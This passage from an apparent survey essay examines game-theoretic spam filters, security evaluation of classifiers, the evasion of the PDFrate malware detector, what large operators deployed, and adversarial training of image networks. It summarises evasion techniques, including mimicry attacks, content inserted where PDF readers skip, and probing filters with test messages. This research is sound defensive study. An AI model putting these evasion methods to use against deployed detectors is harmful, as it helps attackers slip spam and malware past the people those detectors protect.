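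On TREC 2007, most filters performed about equally well, though some of the game filters did slightly better. Both papers attribute the small difference to the short collection period, since training and test emails probably came from nearly the same distribution. This result fits the idea that game filters help when email changes, but it doesn't show which kind of change matters.

### What later email measures

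Old training data become less useful partly because spammers react to filters and partly because they change what they advertise. Fawcett separates these two causes. In April 2003, a flood of spam offered playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and most of the words associated with it soon stopped being useful for predicting spam. In an archive from 2002, "Nigeria" and "Lagos" surged in the same week because of a bank-account scam, and "Christmas" surged late in the year.

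The proportion of spam changes too. In one month of a single user's email, the daily figure ranged from 32% to 90%. This affects the F-measure even if neither the filter nor the spammers' methods change. A filter that catches 90% of spam and flags 5% of legitimate email has an F-measure of 0.94 when 90% of the email is spam, but 0.90 when 32% is. Fawcett points out that the better of two filters at one proportion may be the worse one at another, so testing both on the same email does not solve the problem. The F-measure also gives a lost legitimate email the same weight as a missed spam email, which few providers would accept.

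The spammers in these collections had never encountered Brückner and Scheffer's Nash or Stackelberg filters. They were reacting to the filters in use at the time, so the tests can't show how quickly spammers would have found a way past the game filters. The tests may even be biased in favour of the game filters. If the filters in use resembled the ordinary ones in the comparison, spammers had already practised evading something close to the baseline, but nobody had tried to evade the game filters.

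Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, noted that studies of changes in spam usually rely on historical collections. They proposed including spam filters in the analysis to help identify which changes are reactions to filters.

Another problem with the mailing-list collection is that a filter can score well partly by telling its two sources apart. The legitimate emails come from public lists, while the spam comes from a trap, a set of addresses set up to attract it. Fawcett lists the trap owner's archive among several that nobody designed as controlled research data.

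The researchers also didn't retrain the filters during the test. On the mailing lists, filters trained on the oldest emails had to classify messages sent up to seven years later. A provider would retrain long before then, so the game filters' wins don't show that they would beat an ordinary filter that the provider updates every week.

Even with these problems, the later emails are better evidence than a simulation. The spammers chose their own tactics, including tricks the models can't represent, and the designers could not make them behave as a filter assumed. The game filters could have lost, as the worst-case filter of 2012 did against the support vector machine. In the semi-artificial test, by contrast, the Nash filters had the advantage of facing the equilibrium-playing sender they were designed for.

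The results support the claim that preparing for a spammer who wants lower scores makes a filter trained on only 400 emails last longer. The filter may last longer because it anticipates what spammers do, or because it relies less on any single word and so copes better with all kinds of change. A provider might not care which explanation is right, but the difference matters for judging the assumptions about the attacker, because under the second explanation the filter could work well even if those assumptions were wrong.

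### Security evaluation as a separate step

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned simulated attacks into a general method for comparing classifiers before deployment. They accepted that designers can't predict which attacks a classifier will face, and proposed asking what would happen under several plausible ones. For each attack, the designer specifies:

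- the attacker's goal, such as getting as much spam as possible through the filter
- the attacker's knowledge of the training data, features, learning method and weights, and any feedback the attacker receives
- the attacker's capability, meaning which emails and features they can change and by how much
- the attacker's strategy, which is the best attack given the other three.

The designer then builds a test set that contains both altered and unaltered emails. If the attacker alters a share q of the spam, the spam in the test set follows the distribution

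q · P_attacked(x) + (1 − q) · P_original(x)

Any program that generates attacks can supply the altered emails, so the method works even if the designer has no formula for P_attacked. The designer repeats the test at increasing attack strengths and plots the results.

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated this on the first 20,000 emails of TREC 2007, training on the older half and testing on the newer half. They compared support vector machines and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or obscure up to a fixed number of words in each email, starting with the changes that lowered the score most.

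Without an attack, all eight filters performed very similarly, so a conventional test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Every filter let all the spam through once the spammer could change enough words, between 30 and 50 depending on the filter.

This comparison avoids the circularity because Biggio and colleagues did not train any of the filters against the attack. They also varied the attack's strength, so they did not have to guess how much a delivered email earns. But they chose the attack, and a spammer who finds some changes harder to make than others might produce a different ranking. They acknowledge that the method offers only high-level guidance on simulating attacks and that its results depend on the data. They also suggest adding simulated attacks to the training data, but a designer who does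 this and then tests on the same kind of attack makes the test circular again.

Simulated attacks are better at refuting a claim of security than at confirming one. Biggio and colleagues tested a system that checks both a person's face and fingerprint, which many people believed an impostor could fool only by faking both. At a setting that normally accepts 0.1% of impostors, a perfect copy of the face raised the acceptance rate to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. They noted that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but an impostor who can make one often doesn't need to fake both.

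### An attack on a deployed classifier

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) tested PDFrate, an online service that detects malicious PDF files. Its classifier has 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score is the percentage of trees that label it malicious. The trees use 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name.

Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, tested it against a simulated attacker who gives the six most informative features random values typical of harmless files. They changed the feature lists directly, and accuracy fell sharply. They then altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way, which made the classifier resistant to the attack.

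Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt the classifier and repeated this test, using the ten most informative features. The defence worked as its designers had reported. Then they changed the test in two ways:

1. They carried out the designers' attack on real PDF files. It was largely ineffective, because they could change only five of the ten features and each change affected others. Adding text to one field, for example, also increases the file's size.
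2. They used a different attack, called mimicry, which copies as many feature values as possible from a harmless file. The defence gave no protection, and accuracy fell below 10%. When they trained the classifier on mimicry attacks instead, it became resistant to them.

The original test had therefore used an attack that hardly works on real files and left out one that does. Li and colleagues found that retraining can tolerate a wrong model of the attacker's costs, but in their tests the assumed and actual attacks were more alike. Researchers later had similar problems evaluating defences for neural networks.

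Šrndić and Laskov also attacked the online service itself, without knowing whether it used the defence. They took 100 malicious files from its training data, 97 of which scored 100%. They inserted extra content into a part of each file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate reads, and used a separate analysis tool to check that the malicious code still worked. They knew the definitions of 135 features and could change 68 of them.

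An attacker who knew only the features reduced the median score to about 33% with the more effective of two attacks, which used a substitute classifier of a different type, trained on other data. An attacker who also knew the original training data and the type of classifier reduced the median to 28% through mimicry. The small difference suggests that an attacker may need much less information than a Stackelberg model assumes.

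PDFrate was an easier target than many commercial systems. Its designers had published most of its features, and the version under attack was not retrained. A defender who knew about the inserted content could also detect it easily. The study doesn't test a game-theoretic classifier, but Smutz and Stavrou's defence was likewise designed for a predicted attack, and it failed when the prediction was wrong.

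### What a decisive field test would need

A decisive test would have to let spammers respond to the game filter. A provider could randomly divide its customers' domains into two groups, protecting one with the game filter and the other with an ordinary filter trained on the same email. Both groups would have to be large, because spammers send the same template to many recipients and have little reason to rewrite it for a few accounts.

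Each filter could also score the other group's email without blocking any of it. Suppose after six months the ordinary filter misses 15% of the spam sent to its own group and 9% of the spam sent to the other, while the game filter misses 8% and 7%. New topics and senders should affect both groups about equally, so the differences of 6 points and 1 point would mainly reflect spammers' reactions to each filter. If both filters had the same false-positive rate, the provider would choose between them by comparing their miss rates in their own groups, 15% and 8%.

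The provider would have to fix the assumed payoffs and costs in advance and retrain both filters on the same schedule. People would also have to label a random sample of all incoming email, including what the filters blocked, which could be the most expensive part. To reliably tell a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000, the provider would need about 235,000 labelled legitimate emails in each group. Even then, if a few large operations sent most of the spam, the provider would learn how only a few attackers responded.

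## What operators deployed, and rival explanations

Without such a field test, the best evidence of whether the games were useful in practice is what operators of large filters chose to run. Engineers at Microsoft, Google and Facebook published detailed accounts of their systems in 2007 and 2011, but none of the accounts describes a classifier that solves a game.

### How good the evidence of non-use is

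In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) make the broadest claim, that "to our knowledge" cybersecurity practitioners scarcely use game theory. This is the premise of their review, not a finding. They analysed 80 research papers to find out why the methods had not caught on, and did not survey operators. Their search terms covered topics such as intrusion detection and threat-information sharing, but not spam filters.

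Operators also have good reasons to keep their filters secret. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes Google's system for blocking harmful advertisements but rescales the accuracy figures in its graphs to hide sensitive data. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) names four types of classifier that Facebook used and notes that there were others.

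An operator's silence is weak evidence that it doesn't use a game, unless it would probably have mentioned one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an operator uses a game, before considering its silence. If operators that use games mention them in public only 20% of the time, silence lowers the probability to about 26%. If the operator has published a detailed account of its system, and there was an 80% chance that the account would mention a game if it used one, the omission lowers the probability from 30% to about 8%.

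Google and Facebook are closer to the second case, because both papers cite Dalvi and colleagues' game. There is therefore fairly good evidence that these two companies were not using classifiers from such games around 2011, but the evidence is weak for the many operators that published nothing.

### A possible exception at STRATO

The most likely counterexample is STRATO AG, a German web-hosting company that financed Brückner's doctoral work through a joint project on spam filtering with the University of Potsdam. In his acknowledgements, Brückner says the project gave him the chance "to translate my findings into practice" and thanks STRATO's developers for their patience while he implemented his algorithms.

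Some of his work probably reached STRATO's systems, but perhaps not the games. The dissertation also covers a method for reweighting old training emails to resemble newer ones, which doesn't require a model of the attacker's payoff. In 2006 he had helped build an ordinary filter that learned from millions of emails. In his conclusions, he writes that most of the dissertation's methods require a lot of computation and that not all of them can be applied directly to filters with millions of training emails and hundreds of thousands of features.

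STRATO also funded a tool that did go into use. *Learning to Identify Regular Expressions that Describe Email Campaigns* (Prasse, Sawade and colleagues, 2012), from the same Potsdam department, describes how the tool helps postmasters, the employees who block spam campaigns by hand. Given a batch of emails that spammers generated from one template, it proposes a regular expression, a pattern that matches all of them. For example, one pattern could match "I am 21 years old" and the same sentence with 22 or 23.

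Prasse and colleagues tested the program in regular operation at a commercial email service. The postmasters created 188 patterns, of which they copied 169 from the program's suggestions, edited 12 and wrote 7 themselves. In a separate test, the program's patterns flagged legitimate email less than a tenth as often as the provider's own content filter, which had learned from several million messages.

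Prasse and colleagues state that a commercial provider was using the tool alongside filters based on content and on the sending computer's IP address. The tool needs no estimate of the spammer's payoff or costs. It reacts to a campaign that has already begun, and a postmaster can read each pattern before using it.

### What three large operators described

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) gives a similar account of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. The table compares Hotmail with the systems at Google and Facebook.

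| | Hotmail, 2007 | Google advertisements, 2011 | Facebook, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A new filter in about an hour, from over a million messages | Dozens or hundreds of models, each trained within minutes | New models and features added while the system runs |
| Human input | Labels from more than 100,000 volunteers a day | Trained reviewers, who also write rules | User reports and analysts' rules |
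| Signals outside the text | Sender's IP address and domain | Advertiser's account, links and page layout | IP addresses, account behaviour and user reports |

Microsoft's first filter had been much simpler. It learned from email that 20 users had labelled by hand, and the company did not update it for many months. Spammers soon learned which words to avoid.

Figures from Hotmail support the games' basic premise that spammers respond to the filter. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with numerical codes that an email program displays as the original letters. Filters could detect this trick easily, and spammers had abandoned it by 2004. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible tags, which can be harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%.

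Goodman and colleagues also report that some techniques worked well on a broad range of past email, but that spammers adapted within a week after Hotmail deployed them. Brückner and colleagues' filters did well on later email, but might have stopped doing so just as quickly once spammers encountered them.

Stein and colleagues describe the contest between Facebook and its attackers as a cycle. An attack begins, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, the response blocks the attack, and the attacker eventually notices and changes method. Facebook tried to block attacks sooner and lengthen the time attackers took to adapt, so that attacks would stop being profitable.

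This made speed more important than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather act today with a false-positive rate of 2%, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than act tomorrow with a rate of 1%, when it affects 100,000. Facebook's *my first year fighting spam* (2012) describes a team that was set up to respond to the most pressing threats and built further defences when things were quiet.

Facebook used some ideas from the games without solving a game. Its engineers favoured features that attackers find hard to change, such as IP addresses, over those that are easy to change, such as wording. A cost function expresses the same idea, but here a rough ranking of features by difficulty was enough. Facebook also let suspected phishers see their own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. An attacker who checks only from the sending account then gets a false result for each test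 message, which would defeat the kind of search that Lowd and Meek describe.

Sculley and colleagues come closest to explaining why an operator did not use a game. They write that accurately modelling motivated adversaries, as Dalvi and colleagues attempted, is "problematic in real-world settings". They say this only in passing, while discussing related work, but they were engineers who ran a deployed system and knew about the game-based approach.

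Google sent uncertain cases to human reviewers, partly because this makes it harder for attackers to learn the classifier's behaviour from test inputs. Rules the reviewers wrote accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact but could block a new kind of attack within minutes of its discovery. The most effective automatic classifiers were linear, so the games' reliance on linear models can't explain why Google didn't use the games.

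### Surveys of practice

Some organizations may have lacked the expertise to defend a classifier. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organizations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and government. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kumar and colleagues found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. The same paper cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that practitioners had little awareness of security threats because they prioritized making their systems work.

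Of the 28 organizations Kumar and colleagues interviewed, only 2 built their systems without existing toolkits or platforms, and 10 relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A company that uses such a service can't easily replace the training method with a game solver. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the choices of Google and Facebook, whose engineers cited work on the games. The interviews also took place years after the main period of work on these games, and the sample excluded startups.

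Collins and colleagues instead emphasize that defenders rarely have the information about attackers that the games require. They also argue that game models of intrusion detection find the best settings for fixed parameters but give no procedure for updating them over time. They reached this conclusion by comparing the models' assumptions with what defenders could plausibly know.

Other researchers doubt that real attackers optimize the way many defences assume. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, which show how much a small change to each feature would alter a classifier's output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that attackers on a network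 normally can't see the detector's gradients or query it freely. It argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks therefore use many resources for little benefit.

These findings cast doubt on the assumption that attackers optimize perfectly, but attackers can respond to a classifier without using gradients. Goodman and colleagues describe spammers who opened Hotmail accounts and kept sending test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most successful one.

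### Why an airport used a similar game

Operators used Stackelberg games to schedule patrols even though payoffs were unknown. Los Angeles International Airport began using one in 2007 for patrols across its eight terminals. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) describes such security games as the most successful in real-world use among the standard models for testing game-solving algorithms. It also lists their use in protecting 2,500 square kilometres of conservation land and in screening more than 800 million US air passengers a year.

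In the standard version, the defender chooses the probability of patrolling each target, and the attacker observes these probabilities and picks a target. The schedule is random, so the attacker can't know where the patrol will be on a given day.

The game is much smaller than a spam game. With two identical patrols and eight terminals, for example, the defender has 28 possible assignments and the attacker has 8 possible targets. Each target needs only four payoffs, one for each player if a patrol covers it and one for each if not, so the whole game needs 32. For a spam filter that checks for only ten words, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers.

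The payoffs are also easier to estimate, because they depend largely on places the defender knows well. The values agencies used are still mostly unavailable to outside researchers, so Krever and colleagues built test games from public data, such as the number of people living near a power station or clinic. A designer can justify such an estimate more easily than a guess at what a spammer earns from each delivered email. But an attacker may value targets differently from the defender, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the agencies' estimates.

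A patrol game can also be useful when its payoffs are wrong. Suppose one patrol guards two terminals. An attacker gains 6 at the first and 3 at the second, or nothing if the patrol is there, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The best schedule covers the first terminal two thirds of the time, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 2 at either terminal.

If the first terminal is really worth 12, the attacker can gain 4 on average by attacking it. A defender who knew the correct value would have covered it 80% of the time and limited the average gain to 2.4. But under a predictable rota, the attacker could wait until the patrol was at the second terminal and gain the full 12. The game is therefore much better than a predictable rota, even when the defender's estimate of the terminal's value is off by a factor of two. The alternative to a spam game is stronger than a predictable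 rota, because it is an ordinary filter that the provider retrains often.

Success is also harder to measure at an airport than in email filtering. An email provider receives complaints and new labels every day, so it can quickly tell whether a new filter makes fewer mistakes than the old one. Attacks on airports are so rare that an agency can't compare two schedules by counting the attacks each one missed. It can more easily check that a schedule is unpredictable and covers the most important targets, and a game can produce such schedules by design. The airport's adoption of the game is therefore weak evidence that the game's assumed payoffs were correct.

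### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic assumptions | Google's engineers objected to modelling the attacker | An airport accepted assumed payoffs |
| Computation | Brückner warned that most of his methods were expensive at full scale | The fastest game methods were practical on small samples |
| Small gains over retraining | Operators could retrain within minutes or hours | Researchers could also retrain the game filters |
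| Price of false positives | Postmasters wanted patterns they could trust | Dalvi and colleagues' filter flagged almost no legitimate email in a small test |
| Signals outside the text | All three large operators relied on them | A game could include these signals as features |

Google's remark is important evidence for the first explanation because it is the only direct statement of a reason from an operator. However, the patrol games suggest that operators may tolerate a doubtful model of the attacker if the game is small and the alternative is poor, neither of which was true for spam.

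Computation may have been a bigger obstacle than the small-sample tests suggest. Hotmail could train a filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. The slowest game method could take 150 times as long as ordinary training, which would have been just over six days for Hotmail, and some of its spammers adapted within a week. Hotmail could have used a faster game method or a smaller sample, but with a smaller sample it would have lost much of its advantage in data.

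Frequent retraining also makes the games less valuable. Goodman and colleagues found that filters trained on recent spam performed much better than filters trained on email even a few weeks old. Brückner and colleagues trained both game and ordinary filters on old email, and the games' advantage shrank as the training samples grew. As an invented example, suppose an old ordinary filter misses 20% of spam and an old game filter misses 14%. If daily retraining reduces these figures to 8% and 7%, the game's advantage falls from 6 percentage points to 1. Measuring the real effect would require a test in which both filters receive new labels on the same schedule.

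The risk of false positives gave operators a reason to be cautious about any new filter. Fawcett cites Ken Schneider, the chief technology officer of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that losing even a little legitimate email defeats the purpose of a filter, because users start searching their spam folders for missing messages. Fawcett was unsure whether spam filtering could benefit from data-mining research at all.

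A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs can do more harm than good if attacks are uncommon. Samsinger and colleagues calculate from published results for image classifiers that the undefended classifier makes fewer errors overall when attackers alter less than about 17% of the images. They count all errors equally. If an error on an unaltered image is ten times as harmful as one on an altered image, the same results imply a threshold of about 67%.

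For email, what matters is the share of messages that spammers have disguised to get past the filter, which may be much lower than the share that are spam. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the game filters may have lost less accuracy on ordinary inputs than the image classifiers did. A designer can also raise the penalty for false positives in the game, as Dalvi and colleagues did.

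Signals outside the text leave less spam for a text filter to catch. When Facebook began using IP addresses to detect a phishing attack, the attackers had to switch to botnets and networks of intermediary computers. In the Storm study, Kanich and colleagues estimated that mail servers accepted only about 24% of the pharmacy emails, so most never reached a filter that reads accepted mail. Invalid addresses and blocklists probably explain many of the rejections.

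A game filter would gain the provider little if most of the additional spam it caught came from computers already on a blocklist, but the gain could be substantial if that spam came from computers with no bad record. Spammers could obtain such computers cheaply. Goodman and colleagues report that one botnet operator rented out hijacked machines for $3 a month each.

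## Which objections apply to adversarial training

Few operators adopted the early games, but image recognition researchers had a similar idea in the 2010s. They had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that a simulated attacker has altered in this way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that most of this work developed without close ties to earlier research on spam and malware. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls adversarial training the most reliable defence so far.

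### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with true label y, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's best response to the network, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice of weights, anticipating that response. The problem is therefore a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first.

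Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate which direction of change in each value would raise the loss, and shift every value by 2 in that direction. If this breaks the limit, go back to the nearest permitted image. Do this seven times.
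3. Adjust the network's weights to lower its loss on the altered images.
4. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Researchers call the second step projected gradient descent. This training loop creates new attacks against the current network each time, whereas the 2016 retraining method of Li and colleagues kept every earlier disguised example in the training set.

The adversarially trained network classified 50.0% of test images correctly after a seven-step attack and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training.

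### The attacker's payoff

The min-max objective has no separate payoff for the attacker, who gains whatever the defender loses. As in the earlier zero-sum games, the designer therefore doesn't need to know what an attacker earns from a successful attack.

Some developers have no particular attacker in mind. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a worst-case search can also reveal rare failures in ordinary use. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A developer can use a simulated attacker to look for such failures without estimating what a real attacker would gain.

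The designer still has to decide whose inputs the attacker controls. The usual adversarial training objective alters every image, whatever its class. Applied to spam, it would train the filter to handle honest senders who rewrite their email to get it blocked. Vorobeychik notes that only malicious inputs matter in detection problems, since the people who produce harmless ones have no reason to make them look malicious. The designer can instead alter only the spam, which requires knowing who the attackers are but not what they gain from an attack.

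### Is the zero-sum form a mistake?

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues object to the zero-sum form for a different reason than Brückner and Scheffer did. They accept that the attacker wants the classifier to make mistakes and the defender wants to prevent them, but they object to the loss function used as a proxy for those mistakes.

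The number of mistakes is a whole number, so it jumps as the weights change, and gradient methods can't minimize it. Designers instead use a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. With suitable scaling, this loss is never smaller than the number of mistakes. A defender who lowers the loss therefore lowers the maximum possible number of mistakes, but an attacker can raise it without causing any.

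Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two results:

| | True class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | No |
| Image B | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can choose an altered image that the network still labels correctly, even when a different alteration would cause an error. Training on the chosen image does not address that error. Robey and colleagues argue that the standard method trains against a weaker attacker than intended, and so loses its guarantee of robustness.

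In their alternative, the attacker maximizes the margin by which a wrong class outscores the true one. For each wrong class, the program searches for the change that raises this margin most, then uses the one that gives the largest margin. In the example, the margin is −1 percentage point for A and +2 for B, so the attacker chooses B. If the largest possible margin is zero or less, no permitted change causes a mistake. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

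Robey and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy at the end of training and at the best point in training, which they chose with held-out data.

| Test | Standard method, best | Standard method, end | New method, best | New method, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 83.7% | 83.2% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| 40-step gradient attack | 45.9% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
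| Attack with self-adjusting steps | 44.4% | 42.6% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The main benefit of the new method is that it prevents robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training. A designer who stops the standard method at the right moment loses much less accuracy. When each method is stopped at its best point, the two differ by less than one percentage point against the attack with self-adjusting steps. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because its simulated attacker took 20 steps in training and the standard method's took 10.

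This reformulation still does not require estimating a spammer's income, because both players' underlying goals remain exactly opposed and the attacker's new objective depends only on the network's scores. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument and still calls the zero-sum form ubiquitous.

### A perturbation limit is a cost function

The designer no longer has to set a price for each change, but the set S does the same job. It corresponds to the cost function

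c(δ) = 0 if δ is in S, and infinity otherwise

In adversarial training, the attacker is assumed to be able to make any change within a limit without penalty, but no larger change. Globerson and Roweis made the same kind of assumption when they let the attacker delete up to K words.

Most designers define S with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The limit of 8 per colour value uses the maximum norm, which is the largest single change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and another common norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Vorobeychik finds that early security researchers mainly used the last two, while vision researchers prefer the Euclidean and maximum norms. He attributes the difference to research conventions "rather [than] any principled threat analysis".

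Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such a limit. They looked for a product or service whose attacker would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. The attackers they did find had more freedom:

- Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable, but can crop it or film it from a television screen. The viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind.
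- A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image can draw the image from scratch. There is no original to stay close to.
- A group of people banned from a building can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, in any disguise that doesn't alarm the guards.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Gilmer and colleagues also object that norms measure visibility badly. If an image contains a thin black line on a white background, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes some values by 255, more than 30 times the limit of 8, though hardly anyone would see the difference. They counted well over fifty papers that used norm limits in this way, but knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system. They exempted some of the older work on spam, which had given realistic reasons for its limits.

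### Attacks outside the limit

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well classifiers perform when the attacker ignores the limit used in training. They trained 48 networks on photographs in 100 classes, with each network trained against one or more kinds of attack, and tested them against eight kinds. Six of the eight served as unforeseen attacks, including warping the image and adding simulated fog or snow. A network scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as the best networks trained against that attack.

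| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score, maximum-norm attack | Score, Euclidean attack | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

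Every adversarially trained network in the table did better on the unforeseen attacks than the ordinary one, so the training carries over to some extent. But raising the maximum-norm limit from 4 to 32 lowered the average score on unforeseen attacks by about 10 points, while raising the score on the attack used in training by 16. A designer who tested only the training attack would have chosen one of the worse networks against unforeseen attacks.

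Training on several attacks at once helps only partly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that it usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate network against each attack. They also proved that in some cases no classifier can resist two kinds of attack together.

A simplified version of Tramèr and Boneh's example has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the true class. Each weak feature averages only 0.02 in the direction of the true class, with random noise of standard deviation 1, but their sum averages 200 and also predicts the class well. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can shift the sum by 400, which reverses its average, but can barely affect the strong feature. An attacker who may make changes that add up to 2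 can reverse the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by no more than 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the attacker who makes many small changes, and one that relies on the weak features resists only the attacker who makes one large change. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier for this problem has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

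An attacker can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh showed that small pixel changes combined with a slight rotation can succeed where either method alone would fail, even at full strength.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to update a trained network as new kinds of attack appear, much as email providers retrained their filters. It notes that earlier methods for resisting several attacks assumed that the designer knew all of them in advance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports that training protects against only some new attacks. Its networks learned to cope with geometric shapes that covered part of an image, even when the shapes' structure differed from those in training, but not when their colours did.

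### The reply that the limit is a minimal test

Researchers who use norm limits mostly concede that the limits are unrealistic. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on these attacks, says the norm ball, meaning the set of changes within the limit, "is not the real game". Carlini and colleagues call such limits "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) likewise defends such robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses.

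On this view, a norm limit works like a screening test. A network that fails it is probably unsafe, but passing doesn't show that a network is safe. That is a good reason to test with norm limits but a weaker reason to train with them, because the training can cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads more ordinary signs.

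Failing the test may also matter less than the reply suggests, because a classifier may fail against changes that nobody can make. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a norm limit can make the attacker too strong as well as too weak, because it assumes the attacker completely controls every input value. Šrndić and Laskov found this problem with PDF files, where an attack that worked on lists of features hardly worked on real files.

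### What the worst case covers

As with the earlier worst-case filters, the guarantee also covers attackers who choose badly or know little about the network.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a few secrets. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The weights of a linear spam filter fail the second condition, since Lowd and Meek showed how to infer them from test messages.

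Attackers who know less do achieve less. In the tests of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under a seven-step attack depended on which network the attacker used to compute the changes:

| Network used to compute the attack | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|
| The defended network itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

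The attack from the ordinary copy was almost harmless, while the one from the adversarially trained copy was much more effective. *Defense That Attacks*, which covers 36 network designs, similarly finds that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer much better to other networks than attacks computed on ordinary ones. A company that publishes an adversarially trained network may therefore help attackers against other companies' models.

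### The inner maximization

The guarantee depends on finding the worst change. A gradient search finds a change with a high loss, but another change may have a higher one. If the search finds a change with a loss of 2 when the true maximum is 5, training lowers the loss on the change it found and may leave the maximum at 5.

An older version of adversarial training, which takes a single large step instead of several small ones, can fail badly. Robey and colleagues trained a network this way, and at the end of training it classified 94.2% of images correctly after a one-step attack but only 1.5% after a ten-step attack of the same size. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 75.4%, lower than under the one-step attack. Gilmer and colleagues treat this kind of reversal, in which accuracy rises when the attacker gains power, as a sign that an evaluation is incomplete.

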